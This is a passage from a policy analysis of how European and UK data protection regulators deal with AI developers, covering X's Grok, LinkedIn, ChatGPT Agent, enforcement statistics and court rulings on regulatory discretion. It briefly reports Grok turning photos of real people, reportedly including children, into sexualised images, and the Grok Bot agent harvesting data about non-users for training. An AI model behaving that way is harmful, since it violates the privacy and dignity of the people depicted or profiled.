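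Seven months later, after the EDPB had given its opinion, the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced a formal inquiry on 11 April 2025 into whether X had lawfully used publicly accessible posts to train the Grok models. The inquiry also covers transparency and purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data in ways incompatible with the reason for collecting it. It concerns X's Irish company, which controlled the posts, and covers only the Grok training data that came from that company.

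By the end of 2025 the DPC had sent X several rounds of questions and was still gathering information, according to its annual report. Almost 20 months after opening the inquiry, it does not appear to have announced an outcome. The court case changed X's behaviour within two days but did not settle the law. The inquiry still could, though it has so far led to no published change in what X does.

### Grok's images and the Grok Bot agent

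The DPC opened a second inquiry into X in 2026, this time over sexualised images made with Grok. In January, users discovered that Grok would turn ordinary photographs of real people into such images, as Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) recounts. The victims included women, celebrities and politicians, and reportedly children. The Data Protection Commission (2026) said it had been in contact with X since the first media reports and had notified it of the inquiry on 16 February. It is examining whether X complied with the basic principles of processing, had a legal ground for the processing, built data protection into the product's design, and carried out the required impact assessment.

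RTÉ reported that the European Commission had opened its own investigation the month before under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The ICO also appears to have opened a formal investigation in early February. If so, the Irish and British authorities opened formal investigations into the same conduct within weeks of each other, although no procedure required them to coordinate. They had earlier handled Meta's training plan differently.

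The two regulators might converge here and not on training because few people would defend a tool that makes sexual images of children from their photographs, whereas the balance between a developer's interests and those of someone whose old post is in a dataset is open to argument. Under Hart's distinction between plain and doubtful cases, regulators should agree most readily on the plain ones. Opening an investigation is only the first choice, and the two may still differ over the remedy or how long to take.

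In November 2026 the DPC dealt with X again, over Grok Bot, an AI agent that had gathered information about people other than its users, which X had used to train its models. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relied on a POLITICO report, the DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, and this time the DPC did not have to go to court.

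X may have responded differently in 2026 because the earlier dispute had shown that the DPC was willing to go to court, and with two inquiries open X had reason not to add to its record. The request was also easier to accept. In 2024 the DPC had wanted X to stop using its own users' public posts, while in 2026 it objected to X using information about people who had no dealings with the agent, which is much harder to defend. X suspended the practice, so it is free to propose a revised version later. The DPC has not said whether X must do anything about models it has already trained.

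### LinkedIn

LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, told the DPC in March 2025 that it intended to train its own generative AI models on the personal data of its members in the EU. It planned to begin in early November, which gave the DPC more than seven months to respond. The DPC raised concerns about transparency, the amount of data, sensitive data and members under 18. According to the Data Protection Commission, LinkedIn made four kinds of change:

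1. It improved its notices, so that members could see what data it would use and how to opt out.
2. It reduced the amount of data, using fewer types of personal data from a shorter period.
3. It strengthened its measures to keep the data of under-18s out of training.
4. It added filters to avoid collecting potentially sensitive material from certain pages and groups, including trade union content.

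The second and fourth changes go further than better notices because they protect members who never read the notices. The trade union filter shows what a regulator can add when it knows the product. Article 9 protects data about trade union membership, and a person's posts in a union's LinkedIn group can reveal their membership even if they never mention it directly. The changes are limited, though, since LinkedIn kept the opt-out model and the DPC did not require it to ask for consent.

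The DPC concluded that it did not need to intervene further "at present" because LinkedIn had dealt with its concerns well enough. As with Meta, it said that it had not approved the training or found it compliant. LinkedIn had to send the DPC a report with an updated evaluation of its safeguards within five months of starting, which meant by about early April 2026 for a start in early November. Unlike Meta, LinkedIn could not extend its deadline by training slowly.

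LinkedIn's start date moved little, if at all. The DPC may have been efficient, or LinkedIn may have planned for a long review from the beginning. LinkedIn also applied at a good time, three months after the EDPB published its opinion. It could design its plan around the EDPB's criteria, and the DPC could cite the same criteria when it asked for changes. Meta had made its plan before there was an agreed position.

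In the UK, LinkedIn had acted more like X. It was already training on British members' data in 2024 when the ICO raised concerns, and it suspended the training. That experience may have contributed to LinkedIn's caution in the EU when it approached the DPC in March 2025, in which case the ICO deserves part of the credit for the smooth Irish process.

The ICO has published less about the episode than the DPC has about its own talks. *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) groups LinkedIn with Microsoft and Meta and says that the ICO's work led to better transparency and security, and to companies stopping processing until they could meet their legal obligations. It does not say which company made which change. It estimates that 18 million people in the UK use AI and says that they will benefit, but many of them may never use the three companies' products, so the figure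 is a poor guide to how many people the changes protect.

### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI told the DPC in February 2025 that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent in the EU. The agent can carry out multi-step tasks, such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table. OpenAI trained it to ask the user for confirmation before significant actions, such as completing a reservation or logging in to a private account.

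The DPC reviewed the impact assessment and other documents, then asked OpenAI to demonstrate the back end of the system so that it could see the guardrails the company had described on paper. This is a useful step for a regulator because an impact assessment is the company's own account of its product. The ICO's dispute with Snap had been mostly about the quality of an impact assessment. However, the company also prepares the demonstration, and the DPC has not said whether its staff tested the agent themselves.

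After the demonstration, the DPC asked OpenAI to improve the information it gave users. OpenAI revised the safety and privacy section of its help article, linked to it from the screens that introduce the agent, and added a notice that users should monitor the agent because they were giving it significant authority to act for them. It launched the agent in the EU in July 2025, about five months after first approaching the DPC.

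These are modest changes for a product that can log in to people's accounts. The DPC gives them as examples, so there may have been others, but none that it describes alters what the agent can do or what data it can reach. The DPC may have found the guardrails satisfactory. Another possible reason is that voluntary talks tend to produce clearer notices, because notices are easy for a company to improve and for a regulator to check.

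The DPC's review of a much simpler product points towards the second explanation. In March 2025 it reviewed a customer service chatbot that Etsy, an online marketplace, planned to launch in the EU. The chatbot answers common questions from Etsy's help articles and cannot hold a general conversation. Etsy added a link on the greeting screen and put its retention periods in its privacy policy, then launched the chatbot in September. The two products carry very different risks, but the published changes are similar. LinkedIn's filters and smaller dataset show that supervision engagement can produce more substantial changes, at least when the dispute is about training data.

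The changes to ChatGPT Agent also helped only its users. People whose emails are in a user's inbox will not see OpenAI's notices and cannot monitor the agent. Seventeen months after the launch, the DPC issued a public statement on agents in general that was mainly about these people.

### The commitments of December 2026

In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), published on 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) described agents' access to private email and messages as on an "unprecedented scale". It said the people who wrote the messages were likely to know nothing about the agent. Several global technology companies had planned to train their models on data taken from private message services through agents or similar tools. After talks over the preceding weeks, they committed to the DPC not to do so.

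The DPC stated its legal view more firmly than it had in its talks with Meta and LinkedIn. It said that training on private communications is a serious intrusion on users and non-users and "is not compliant with the GDPR". In Kaplow's terms, the DPC turned part of a vague standard into something close to a rule, which companies can follow without doing their own balancing. But it did so in a press statement, without naming the articles such training would break or explaining its reasoning. A company cannot appeal against a press statement, and the other European authorities have had no draft decision to comment on.

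The DPC was more cautious about sensitive data, such as health information that an agent might find in a connected app. Companies may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which restates existing law. Several companies have promised not to train on it, but the DPC is still in talks on this and other issues.

The DPC left a good deal out of its account. It did not name the companies or say how many there were, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* also noted. X may or may not be among them, since the Grok Bot suspension fits the description only in part. The DPC also did not disclose:

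- whether any company had already trained on private messages, and what would happen to the resulting models if so
- whether the commitments are permanent, and whether they are in writing
- what counts as a private communication, for example whether an agent's own summary of an email does
- how it will check that the companies keep their word

These omissions matter because the commitments have less legal force than X's undertaking of 2024. A company that breaks a promise to a court risks contempt proceedings, but breaking an informal commitment to the DPC does not disobey an order, so the DPC would have to show that the training itself broke the GDPR before it could fine anyone. The DPC has at least told the companies its view on that question in advance, and it says it will take further action where necessary. But outsiders cannot report a broken promise if they do not know who made it,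 which is one of the drawbacks of voluntary talks that Davis's theory predicts.

The DPC obtained the commitments within weeks, which is still impressive. An inquiry into each company would have taken years, and the models would have been trained by then. It may have helped that the firms apparently compete with each other, since a company gives up less by leaving private messages alone if its rivals do the same.

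### Does attitude decide the tool?

The table sets out how each case began and what came of it.

| Company and product | How the regulator learned of it | Tool used | Change obtained | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, training Grok (2024) | Talks with X over several months; X began before they ended | High Court application | X stopped using 87 days of posts and deleted them | 2 days from the court papers; 93 days from the start of processing |
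| X, training Grok (2025) | Already known from the court case | Formal inquiry | None announced | Open since April 2025 |
| X, Grok's sexualised images (2026) | Media reports | Formal inquiry | None announced | Open since February 2026 |
| X, Grok Bot (2026) | Not public | Request to stop | X suspended training on data about other people | Not public |
| LinkedIn, EU training (2025) | LinkedIn told the DPC | Recommendations and a follow-up report | Less data, filters, protection for under-18s, better notices | More than seven months, before launch |
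| LinkedIn, UK training (2024) | Not public | Concerns raised by the ICO, without a formal order | LinkedIn suspended training | Not public |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent (2025) | OpenAI told the DPC | Document review, demonstration and recommendations | Clearer information for users | About five months, before launch |
| Several unnamed companies, agents (2026) | Not public | Talks | Promises not to train on private messages | Weeks |

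The company's attitude appears to decide the outcome. LinkedIn and OpenAI came to the DPC before they launched and accepted its recommendations. X started early, refused to stop, and ended up in court. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid predicts this sequence.

The DPC's cases outside AI also suggest that it rewards cooperation. The City of Dublin Education and Training Board, a public body, suffered a data breach and refused for over two years to tell the people affected, although the DPC had asked it to. After seeing the draft decision, the Board accepted every finding and apologised. The DPC then fined it €125,000, substantially less than the range it had proposed. The DPC responded differently to TikTok, which told an inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there. The DPC expressed "deep concern" about the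 inaccurate evidence and opened a second inquiry that July.

However, attitude does not explain all of X's treatment. When the DPC opened its inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025, X had already given its undertaking and deleted the data. If cooperation were enough to avoid a formal inquiry, X had a fair claim to avoid one by then. The DPC may have opened the inquiry because X had processed the posts before adequate safeguards were in place, whereas LinkedIn had not yet begun. If so, a company's treatment depends on whether any harm has already happened when the regulator steps in.

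The effects of timing and attitude are hard to separate because a cooperative company is also likely to approach the regulator early. The Grok Bot case comes closest to separating them. X had already used the data, as it had in 2024, but it agreed to stop, and the DPC did not go to court. LinkedIn's suspension in the UK fits the same pattern. Both cases suggest that starting to use data early exposes a company to intervention, and that refusing to stop leads to stronger enforcement. Two cases cannot establish this, and the DPC could still open an inquiry into Grok Bot.

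A regulator's choice of enforcement tool also influences companies' attitudes. OpenAI approached the DPC about six months after the regulator took X to court, and LinkedIn did so a month later. Their lawyers would have known that the DPC had asked a judge to stop a company's AI training for the first time, and that it had succeeded in two days. OpenAI also had its experience in Italy, where it had launched before dealing with a regulator. A company's cooperation in 2025 may therefore reflect what regulators had done to it, or to a competitor, the year before.

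## Activity figures and statistical studies

The cases so far became public, usually because a company clashed with a regulator or a regulator announced a success. Most dealings between AI developers and data protection authorities never reach the news. The regulators' own totals cover many more of them, and economists have measured how thousands of companies reacted to the GDPR. Either source could show whether X and LinkedIn are typical, as long as it is clear what the figures count.

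### What the Irish regulator counts

The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in September that it had dealt with companies over approximately 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies include Airbnb, Apple, Microsoft, Pinterest and TikTok as well as those already discussed. The products range from large language models to age checks, facial recognition and recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next. The list also includes DeepSeek, which had told the Garante that European law did not apply to it, so being listed does not show that a company cooperated.

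The DPC reports a significant increase in this work and attributes it partly to generative AI. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan said in May 2026 that AI accounted for 25% of all the DPC's engagement with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of the AI-related engagement. On those figures, about a fifth of the DPC's engagement with controllers concerns generative AI.

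The DPC's supervision engagements on all subjects have also grown quickly, rising 61% from 757 in 2024 (Hayes Solicitors, *DPC publishes its Annual Report for 2024*) to 1,222 in 2025 (Arthur Cox, *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*). Of these, 498 concerned multinational technology companies. The law firm William Fry's *A Record-Breaking Year* gives 298, but this is a misprint, since its figures for the other six sectors add up to 724, leaving 498 of the 1,222.

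Combining these totals is risky. If Ryan's 25% applies to the 498, the DPC had about 125 AI engagements in a year. If it applies to all 1,222, the DPC had about 305. That would be far more than the number of AI products it dealt with in five years, so it must have counted several engagements for the same product.

Engagements also vary widely. The supervision chapter of the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes talks with primary schools that asked for too much information before offering a child a place, a review of supermarkets, and the DPC's comments on a consumer protection code for financial firms. The draft code would have let firms keep people's details for six years if they asked for an insurance quote but did not buy, and the final version cut this to 12 months. That one change probably affects more people than dozens of talks with individual schools,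 but the total number of engagements does not reflect this.

In 2025 the DPC started 57% (about 284) of the 498 engagements with multinational technology companies, and the companies started the rest. The DPC made first contact more often even though it calls supervision voluntary and advises companies to contact it early, as LinkedIn did when it described its training plan more than seven months ahead. The 2025 figures cover all subjects, so the split for AI may differ.

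### Transparency and the 72%

Transparency was the most prominent problem in the AI work of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Woollacott (2026) wrote in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of "decisions" by the supervision staff involved it. The word "decisions" is misleading because supervision does not produce formal decisions. The DPC labels its charts of the most common issues as counts of issues cited in AI recommendations, so the 72% is most likely a share of those recommendations. It does not mean that 72% of AI products broke the transparency rules or that the DPC ruled against them.

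Some companies had a reason for saying little, because a fraud detection system works less well if fraudsters know how it works, or even that it exists. The DPC accepted this concern but told companies that disclosure after processing does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand. It also criticised notices that were hard to find and notices attached to features that the people affected never used. The second fault is common in AI training, because a notice inside a chatbot does not reach someone who never uses it but whose old posts helped to train it.

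Transparency may also lead the list because notices are easy to improve, as the modest changes to ChatGPT Agent and Etsy's chatbot suggest. The DPC's other main subject, whether companies could rely on legitimate interests for training, is harder to resolve in a recommendation.

### What happens when a company refuses

Most of the DPC's AI engagements ended in recommendations. The DPC says it is ready to intervene urgently when a company leaves serious risks in place, but its announcement does not give the number of recommendations companies rejected. The best-known example is still X, which refused to stop training Grok and was in the High Court within two weeks. From 2021 to 2025, the DPC publicly announced formal inquiries into generative AI training at two companies. It opened one in September 2024 into whether Google should have done an impact assessment before training PaLM 2, and one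 in April 2025 into Grok.

Two inquiries for about 180 products is a rate of roughly 1%. A rate this low, like a low number of fines, could mean either that companies take the regulator seriously or that the regulator settles for too little.

The DPC's figures for fines do not resolve this either. They moved in the opposite direction to its engagements:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision engagements, all sectors | 757 | 1,222 |
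| New cases received | About 11,100 | 16,160 |
| Fines imposed | Over €652 million | €530.77 million |

Hayes Solicitors gives the 2023 total for fines as €1.55 billion, so fines fell for two years in a row. But annual totals depend on a few very large decisions, and nearly all of the 2025 total came from one €530 million fine on TikTok. The number of new cases is a better sign of pressure on the DPC, which concluded 11,734 cases in 2025, about 4,400 fewer than it received, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). This growing backlog gives the DPC a practical reason to prefer talks that end in weeks or months.

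By September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines since the GDPR began to apply but had collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is less than half of 1%. An Irish court has to confirm a fine before the company owes it, and appeals can delay payment for years, which weakens the deterrent.

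### Ten developers in the UK

The ICO ran a narrower programme for developers of foundation models and had engaged 11 of them by March 2026. The Information Commission announced results from ten developers on 8 October, eight days after it replaced the ICO, so the ICO did most of the work behind those results.

Journalists described the same result differently. Stan (2026) wrote in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ten developers had changed their data practices. DIGIT (2026) wrote in *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* that the regulator had "secured" improvements. Poireault (2026) wrote in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that the firms had committed to make them. Privacy Laws & Business was the most careful, writing in *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* that the companies "have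 made, or committed to make," changes.

Under the last wording, the total of ten could consist mostly of finished changes or mostly of promises, and a developer that rewrote one paragraph of its privacy policy counts the same as one that removed sensitive data from its training set. The fall from 11 developers to ten could mean that one developer had nothing to change, was still in talks, or had refused.

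Anyone can check online whether a developer has published the clearer notice it promised. But the regulator needs access to the developer's systems or staff to find out whether the developer filters sensitive data before training, or can act on an erasure request once a model has learned from the data. Since February 2026 the regulator has been able to demand technical reports and compel interviews. If it never uses these powers in this programme, it will have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

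In January 2026 the ICO estimated that 18 million AI users will benefit from its work. The estimate leaves out people who never use AI but whose posts are in the training data, and who arguably need the regulator more. The ICO also reported that more than 300 people attended each of its AI webinars and that over 85% of those who gave feedback found them useful. These figures do not show whether any attendee's employer changed a product afterwards.

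### What a count of accepted advice leaves out

All these totals have the same flaw. A regulator can count the advice it gave and the advice companies accepted, but not the harm its advice prevented or the plans companies never disclosed.

An invented example shows how far this can distort the picture. Suppose that companies plan 50 AI products in a year that would each break the law. They show 30 to the regulator and change 24 on its advice, so 26 unlawful products reach the public. The next year, the regulator has a tougher reputation. Companies again plan 50 such products, but they fix or abandon 20 before talking to anyone. They show the regulator 20 of the remaining 30 and change 16, so 14 unlawful products reach the public, down from 26.

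| Invented figures | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that would break the law | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed or dropped before any contact | 0 | 20 |
| Changed on the regulator's advice | 24 | 16 |
| Reached the public with the fault | 26 | 14 |

The number of improvements in the regulator's annual report would fall from 24 to 16. A regulator that wanted high totals would do better if it were known as easy to talk to, because companies would then bring it more plans to correct.

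Counts can also overstate a regulator's influence. A company that expects to give something up has a reason to ask for more than it needs, for example by proposing to use ten years of posts when five would do. The regulator then records a reduction, though the company lost nothing it needed. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether this happened in a given case, and the DPC might not know either.

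The Data Protection Commission's December 2026 statement on AI agents said that several companies had planned to train on private messages and had promised not to. This count seems unlikely to be padded, because few companies would invent such an embarrassing plan as a bargaining chip. But the Commission knew about the plans because it was already in talks with those companies. The count leaves out any company that has done the same thing without telling anyone, and that company's users may be worse off than those of the companies that came forward.

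The DPC concludes from its review that early engagement is the most effective path to responsible innovation. Its figures are not enough to test this, since they cover only companies it engaged with. A test would have to compare them with similar companies that did not engage with it, or that faced an inquiry from the start, and measure how each group treated people's data afterwards. With less work than such a study, regulators could make their counts more informative by publishing how many recommendations companies refused and how many of the accepted ones the regulators later checked. LinkedIn's report on its safeguards is one such check, but the DPC has not included it in a published total.

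### Formal decisions on generative AI

Authorities usually publish their formal decisions, so these are easier to count than talks. The table lists the main formal steps on generative AI, excluding requests and recommendations.

| Authority | Company and product | Formal step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante | Luka, Replika | Order in February 2023; final decision in April 2025 | €5 million fine |
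| Garante | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Order in March 2023; final decision in November 2024 | Order lifted after four weeks; €15 million fine, annulled in March 2026 |
| Garante | GEDI, a newspaper publisher that planned to share its archive with OpenAI | Warning in November 2024 | No fine |
| Garante | DeepSeek | Order in January 2025 | Still in force, it appears |
| Garante | Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images | Order in October 2025 | Processing of Italian users' data restricted |
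| ICO | Snap, My AI | Preliminary notice in October 2023; decision in May 2024 | No order |
| ICO | X, Grok's sexualised images | Investigation in February 2026, it appears | None announced |
| DPC | Google, PaLM 2 | Inquiry opened in September 2024 | Not a decision in itself |
| DPC | X, training of Grok | High Court application in August 2024; inquiry opened in April 2025 | Undertaking in court; no outcome of the inquiry announced |
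| DPC | X, Grok's sexualised images | Inquiry opened in February 2026 | None announced |

The Garante has taken as many formal steps as the ICO and the DPC combined and has used the widest range of powers, from a warning to a fine. The ICO has completed one formal case, which ended without an order. The DPC has opened inquiries and gone to court once.

Part of this pattern follows from the rules on jurisdiction, since the Garante could act alone against Luka, OpenAI and DeepSeek, while the DPC has to consult the other authorities before it decides a case on Google or X. The ICO can also act alone, so the statutory text explains little about why it has issued so few decisions. In its January 2026 list of work, the ICO uses the words "enforcement action" only for facial recognition cases, against Clearview AI and the leisure company Serco Leisure, and refers to "intervening directly" with developers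 of generative AI. Both technologies fall under the same articles, so the difference must come from the ICO's choices or from how clear the infringements were.

### One fine and no survivors

In March 2026, the day after OpenAI's fine was annulled, a lawyer published a commentary on Europe's record on generative AI, subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called Decision 755 the only final enforcement action in Europe about the period when generative AI reached the public.

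Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. The French authority had received at least five complaints, and the Polish one acted on a complaint from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about invented biographical details. None had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch when the commentary was written. Its author remembers an official from another country saying, shortly after the Italian fine, that their authority's decision was ready and would appear soon, but it never did. OpenAI's Irish establishment probably explains part of this, because the authorities had to pass continuing infringements to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

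The claim is weaker for generative AI in general. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the company behind the generative chatbot Replika, €5 million. That case began with an order in February 2023, within the period that the commentary treats as ChatGPT's launch. So there were at least two fines, and the Rome court annulled only OpenAI's. The Garante's order against DeepSeek also appears to survive, as the commentary mentions.

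"Zero survivors" also gives little indication of whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court annulled the fine because it thought the case belonged to Ireland. The author could not have known this on the day because the court had not yet published its reasons.

Counting only fines would also leave out most of what regulators achieved. The commentary includes these other results, crediting the Garante's ban with OpenAI's new notice, opt-out and age checks, and the DPC with Meta's pause and revised safeguards. Some of its praise goes too far. It says that without regulators OpenAI would not have set up in Europe or published a European privacy policy, but OpenAI was already setting up its Irish subsidiary in the week of the data breach, before the ban. It also says that Meta's final plan bore little resemblance to the first, although Meta still trained on adults' public posts unless they objected.

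Its best point is that private talks, unlike a published decision, do not tell a company's competitors what the law requires.

### Guidance in place of decisions

Authorities have filled some of this gap with guidance. *How the Legal Basis for AI Training is Framed…* (Wenlong Li, Yueming Zhang, Qingqing Zheng and Aolan Li, *International Data Privacy Law*, 2026) compares how authorities in several jurisdictions describe the legal ground for AI training, in both guidelines and interventions, and considers the prospect of global convergence. The Cross-Border Data Forum cites the study as evidence of a widening gap between the amount of guidance and the number of formal decisions.

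Unlike case histories, a study of this kind can test whether authorities read the same article differently enough that their disagreement might explain why companies behave differently. If they read it in much the same way, enforcement is the more likely explanation. However, guidance is an imperfect measure of what an authority believes, because an authority can publish a strict guideline and never enforce it. Companies may also pay more attention to how an authority treated the last company than to its guidance.

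Alongside its announcement of 8 October, the UK regulator published expectations for developers of generative AI on five topics, including transparency, the legal ground and people's rights. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds that these broadly agree with the EDPB's position. The two differ in practical detail, in the documents they expect from developers, and in their treatment of sensitive data. The difference on sensitive data could affect what a company does, since scraped text always contains some. But the main standards are close enough that a disagreement about legitimate interests can hardly explain Meta's seven-month gap in 2024 and 2025.

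### Measuring strictness across countries

Economists avoid the flaws of regulators' own counts by measuring what companies do. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. One week after that date, sites were using 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, and Google's and Facebook's services gained share.

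Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators watched most closely. The GDPR's wording stayed the same throughout 2018, so this result helps separate the effect of enforcement from that of the text. Companies apparently cut back when the law arrived, then returned to their old vendors where they saw little risk. The comparison is imperfect because advertising vendors also tend to use more personal data than, say, a service that hosts fonts, so the law itself demanded more of the sites that used them.

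In *Regulating Privacy Online* (2024), the same three economists used analytics data from 1,084 online firms. They compared the change around May 2018 with the change around the same weeks of 2017 to remove seasonal effects. Recorded page views and online sales from EU users fell by about 12%. Part of this fall was real and part was missing data, because visitors who refuse tracking disappear from a firm's records. The economists could only put bounds on how much each contributed. Like a regulator's count of disclosed plans, the data came from a process that the law had changed.

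Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than if they had followed the American trend.

These estimates combine the effect of the law with that of all its enforcers. Researchers can separate the two by comparing countries whose authorities differ in strictness. Suppose websites in strict country A cut their vendors from 20 to 16, while those in lenient country B cut theirs from 20 to 18. Since the law is the same in both countries, the extra cut of two vendors in A is an estimate of the effect of greater strictness. This method, called difference-in-differences, is valid only if sites in both countries would have followed the same trend under equally strict authorities.

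Several problems make it hard to apply to AI developers:

- **Measuring strictness.** By the total of its fines, Ireland is one of the strictest authorities in Europe. By the money it has collected, it is among the more lenient, and by formal steps on generative AI it is behind Italy. Fines also depend on which companies have their headquarters in a country, so a ranking by fines partly measures where large companies are.
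- **Public attitudes.** A country with a strict authority may also have citizens who care more about privacy and complain more. Companies there might behave better even if the authority did nothing.
- **Spillovers.** Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that even sites outside the GDPR's reach cut their use of outside vendors. If sites in lenient countries also react to strict authorities elsewhere, the method underestimates the effect. In the invented case, if B's sites would have cut only one vendor without A's example, strictness really adds three.
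- **The one-stop-shop.** A small German website answers to a German authority, so the regulator varies with the site's home. Meta, X and LinkedIn answer to the DPC for users in all 30 EEA countries, so comparing their French users with their Italian ones reveals nothing about the French and Italian authorities.

The last problem is the most serious for AI training. Studies of websites can compare tens of thousands of sites, but only a handful of companies train large models on their own users' posts, and almost all of them have the same lead authority. Researchers can also compare the UK regulator and, for companies that had no EU establishment, the Italian cases from before February 2024. With so few regulators and companies, a matched case such as Meta's training plan is more informative than a regression.

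## Court rulings on what regulators may do

Courts can overturn regulators' decisions, and one has already annulled the best-known formal decision on generative AI, the Italian fine on OpenAI. The EU's Court of Justice and the English Court of Appeal have ruled more generally on how much discretion the GDPR leaves regulators. Other cases have dealt with ChatGPT in Rome, Meta's training plan in Cologne, and decisions against Amazon in Luxembourg and TikTok in Ireland.

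### Leaving a breach unpunished

In the *Land Hessen* case (C-768/21), an employee of a German savings bank looked up a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined the employee and reported the breach to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, but it did not tell the customer because it thought the risk was low. The customer found out by chance and complained. When the commissioner took no action against the bank, the customer went to court to demand a fine.

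On 26 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an authority does not have to use a corrective power every time it finds a breach. The full ruling, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), allows authorities to refrain only exceptionally. They must always "react appropriately" to remedy a breach, and must use a corrective power where that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. They may refrain only if the company has already put matters right and is processing data lawfully, and if refraining would not undermine strong enforcement. The headline of the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Personal data protection* (2024), makes this discretion sound broader. A complainant still has no right to insist on a fine.

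These duties begin only when an authority finds a breach. The DPC made no finding on Meta's or LinkedIn's training, so *Land Hessen* did not require it to do anything more. Before a company starts training there is no breach to find, so an authority that resolves every issue at that stage is never subject to the strictest limit on its discretion. The exception might have allowed the DPC to take no action against X after the company deleted its users' posts, but the DPC opened an inquiry.

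### Full review of decisions, none of advice

In *SCHUFA* (C-26/22 and C-64/22), the Court of Justice considered how closely courts may review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint. Two people had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to delete its records of their discharge from remaining debts. Germany's public insolvency register removes such entries after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years, as allowed by an industry code of conduct that data protection authorities had approved. The Hesse data protection commissioner rejected both complaints, then argued that a court could check only whether it had handled them, investigated them to an appropriate extent and reported the outcome.

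The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) held that a court must be able to examine every question of fact and law behind a regulator's binding decision, including a decision to reject a complaint. It then applied the legitimate interests test and found that SCHUFA could not lawfully keep the data for longer than six months, although regulators had accepted three years. In Kaplow's terms, the Court turned a standard into a rule. A comparable ruling on AI training would leave the Irish and Italian authorities much less room to disagree.

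The Court left the choice of remedy to the authority. A judge may check that the authority stayed within the limits of its discretion, but may not replace a reprimand with a fine just because the judge thinks a fine would be better. Courts in the EU therefore make the final decision on whether a company broke the law, while authorities keep most of the control over the remedy.

Recital 143 of the GDPR, which the Court cited in *SCHUFA*, excludes non-binding measures, such as an authority's opinions and advice, from the right to go to court. Neither Meta nor noyb could therefore have appealed against the DPC's recommendations on training, whereas either could have challenged a formal decision on every point. The same applies to the DPC's statement that training on private messages breaks the GDPR. An authority that doubts its legal case therefore has a reason to prefer talks to a formal decision,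 although speed alone is reason enough.

Courts can still step in when an authority declines to investigate. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital advertising, the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025 over a complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data, filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The court rejected the DPC's argument that reopening the investigation would cause delay. But the complaint was by then more than six years old, so such rulings give little protection against a product that is about to launch.

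### The English reading of the same articles

The leading English case also began with a complaint. Ben Delo asked Wise Payments, a financial company, for the personal data it held, and Wise refused to hand over much of it. The Information Commissioner read the correspondence, told Delo that Wise had probably complied with the law, and took no further action. Delo sued Wise, which settled and provided the data. He also challenged the Commissioner separately. The Court of Appeal decided *The King (on the application of Ben Peter Delo) v Information Commissioner* (2023) even though Delo already had the data, because the question it raised affected everyone who complains to the regulator.

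Lord Justice Warby held that the Commissioner need not rule on the merits of each complaint. According to Panopticon's *Delo* (2023), a barristers' note on the judgment, he found nothing in Articles 57, 77 or 78 of the UK GDPR that suggests such a duty. The Commissioner must investigate "to the extent appropriate" and give the complainant some kind of outcome, which can be "likely to be compliant". The Commissioner may also consider limited resources and the complainant's freedom to sue the company directly. The ICO (2023) welcomed the judgment as confirmation of its broad discretion.

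The Court of Appeal gave its judgment on 10 October 2023, eight weeks before *SCHUFA*. Rulings of the EU court do not bind British courts but may influence the regulator, according to a Mondaq note on *Land Hessen*. In *Dr Michael Guy Smith v Information Commissioner* (2025), the Upper Tribunal confirmed that judges should decide for themselves what steps were appropriate, while giving weight to the Commissioner's view as the expert regulator. The regulator had overlooked one of Smith's emails, and the tribunal might have ordered an answer to it. But the appeal failed because Smith had challenged the merits of the Commissioner's decision, which a complainant can do only through judicial review in the High Court.

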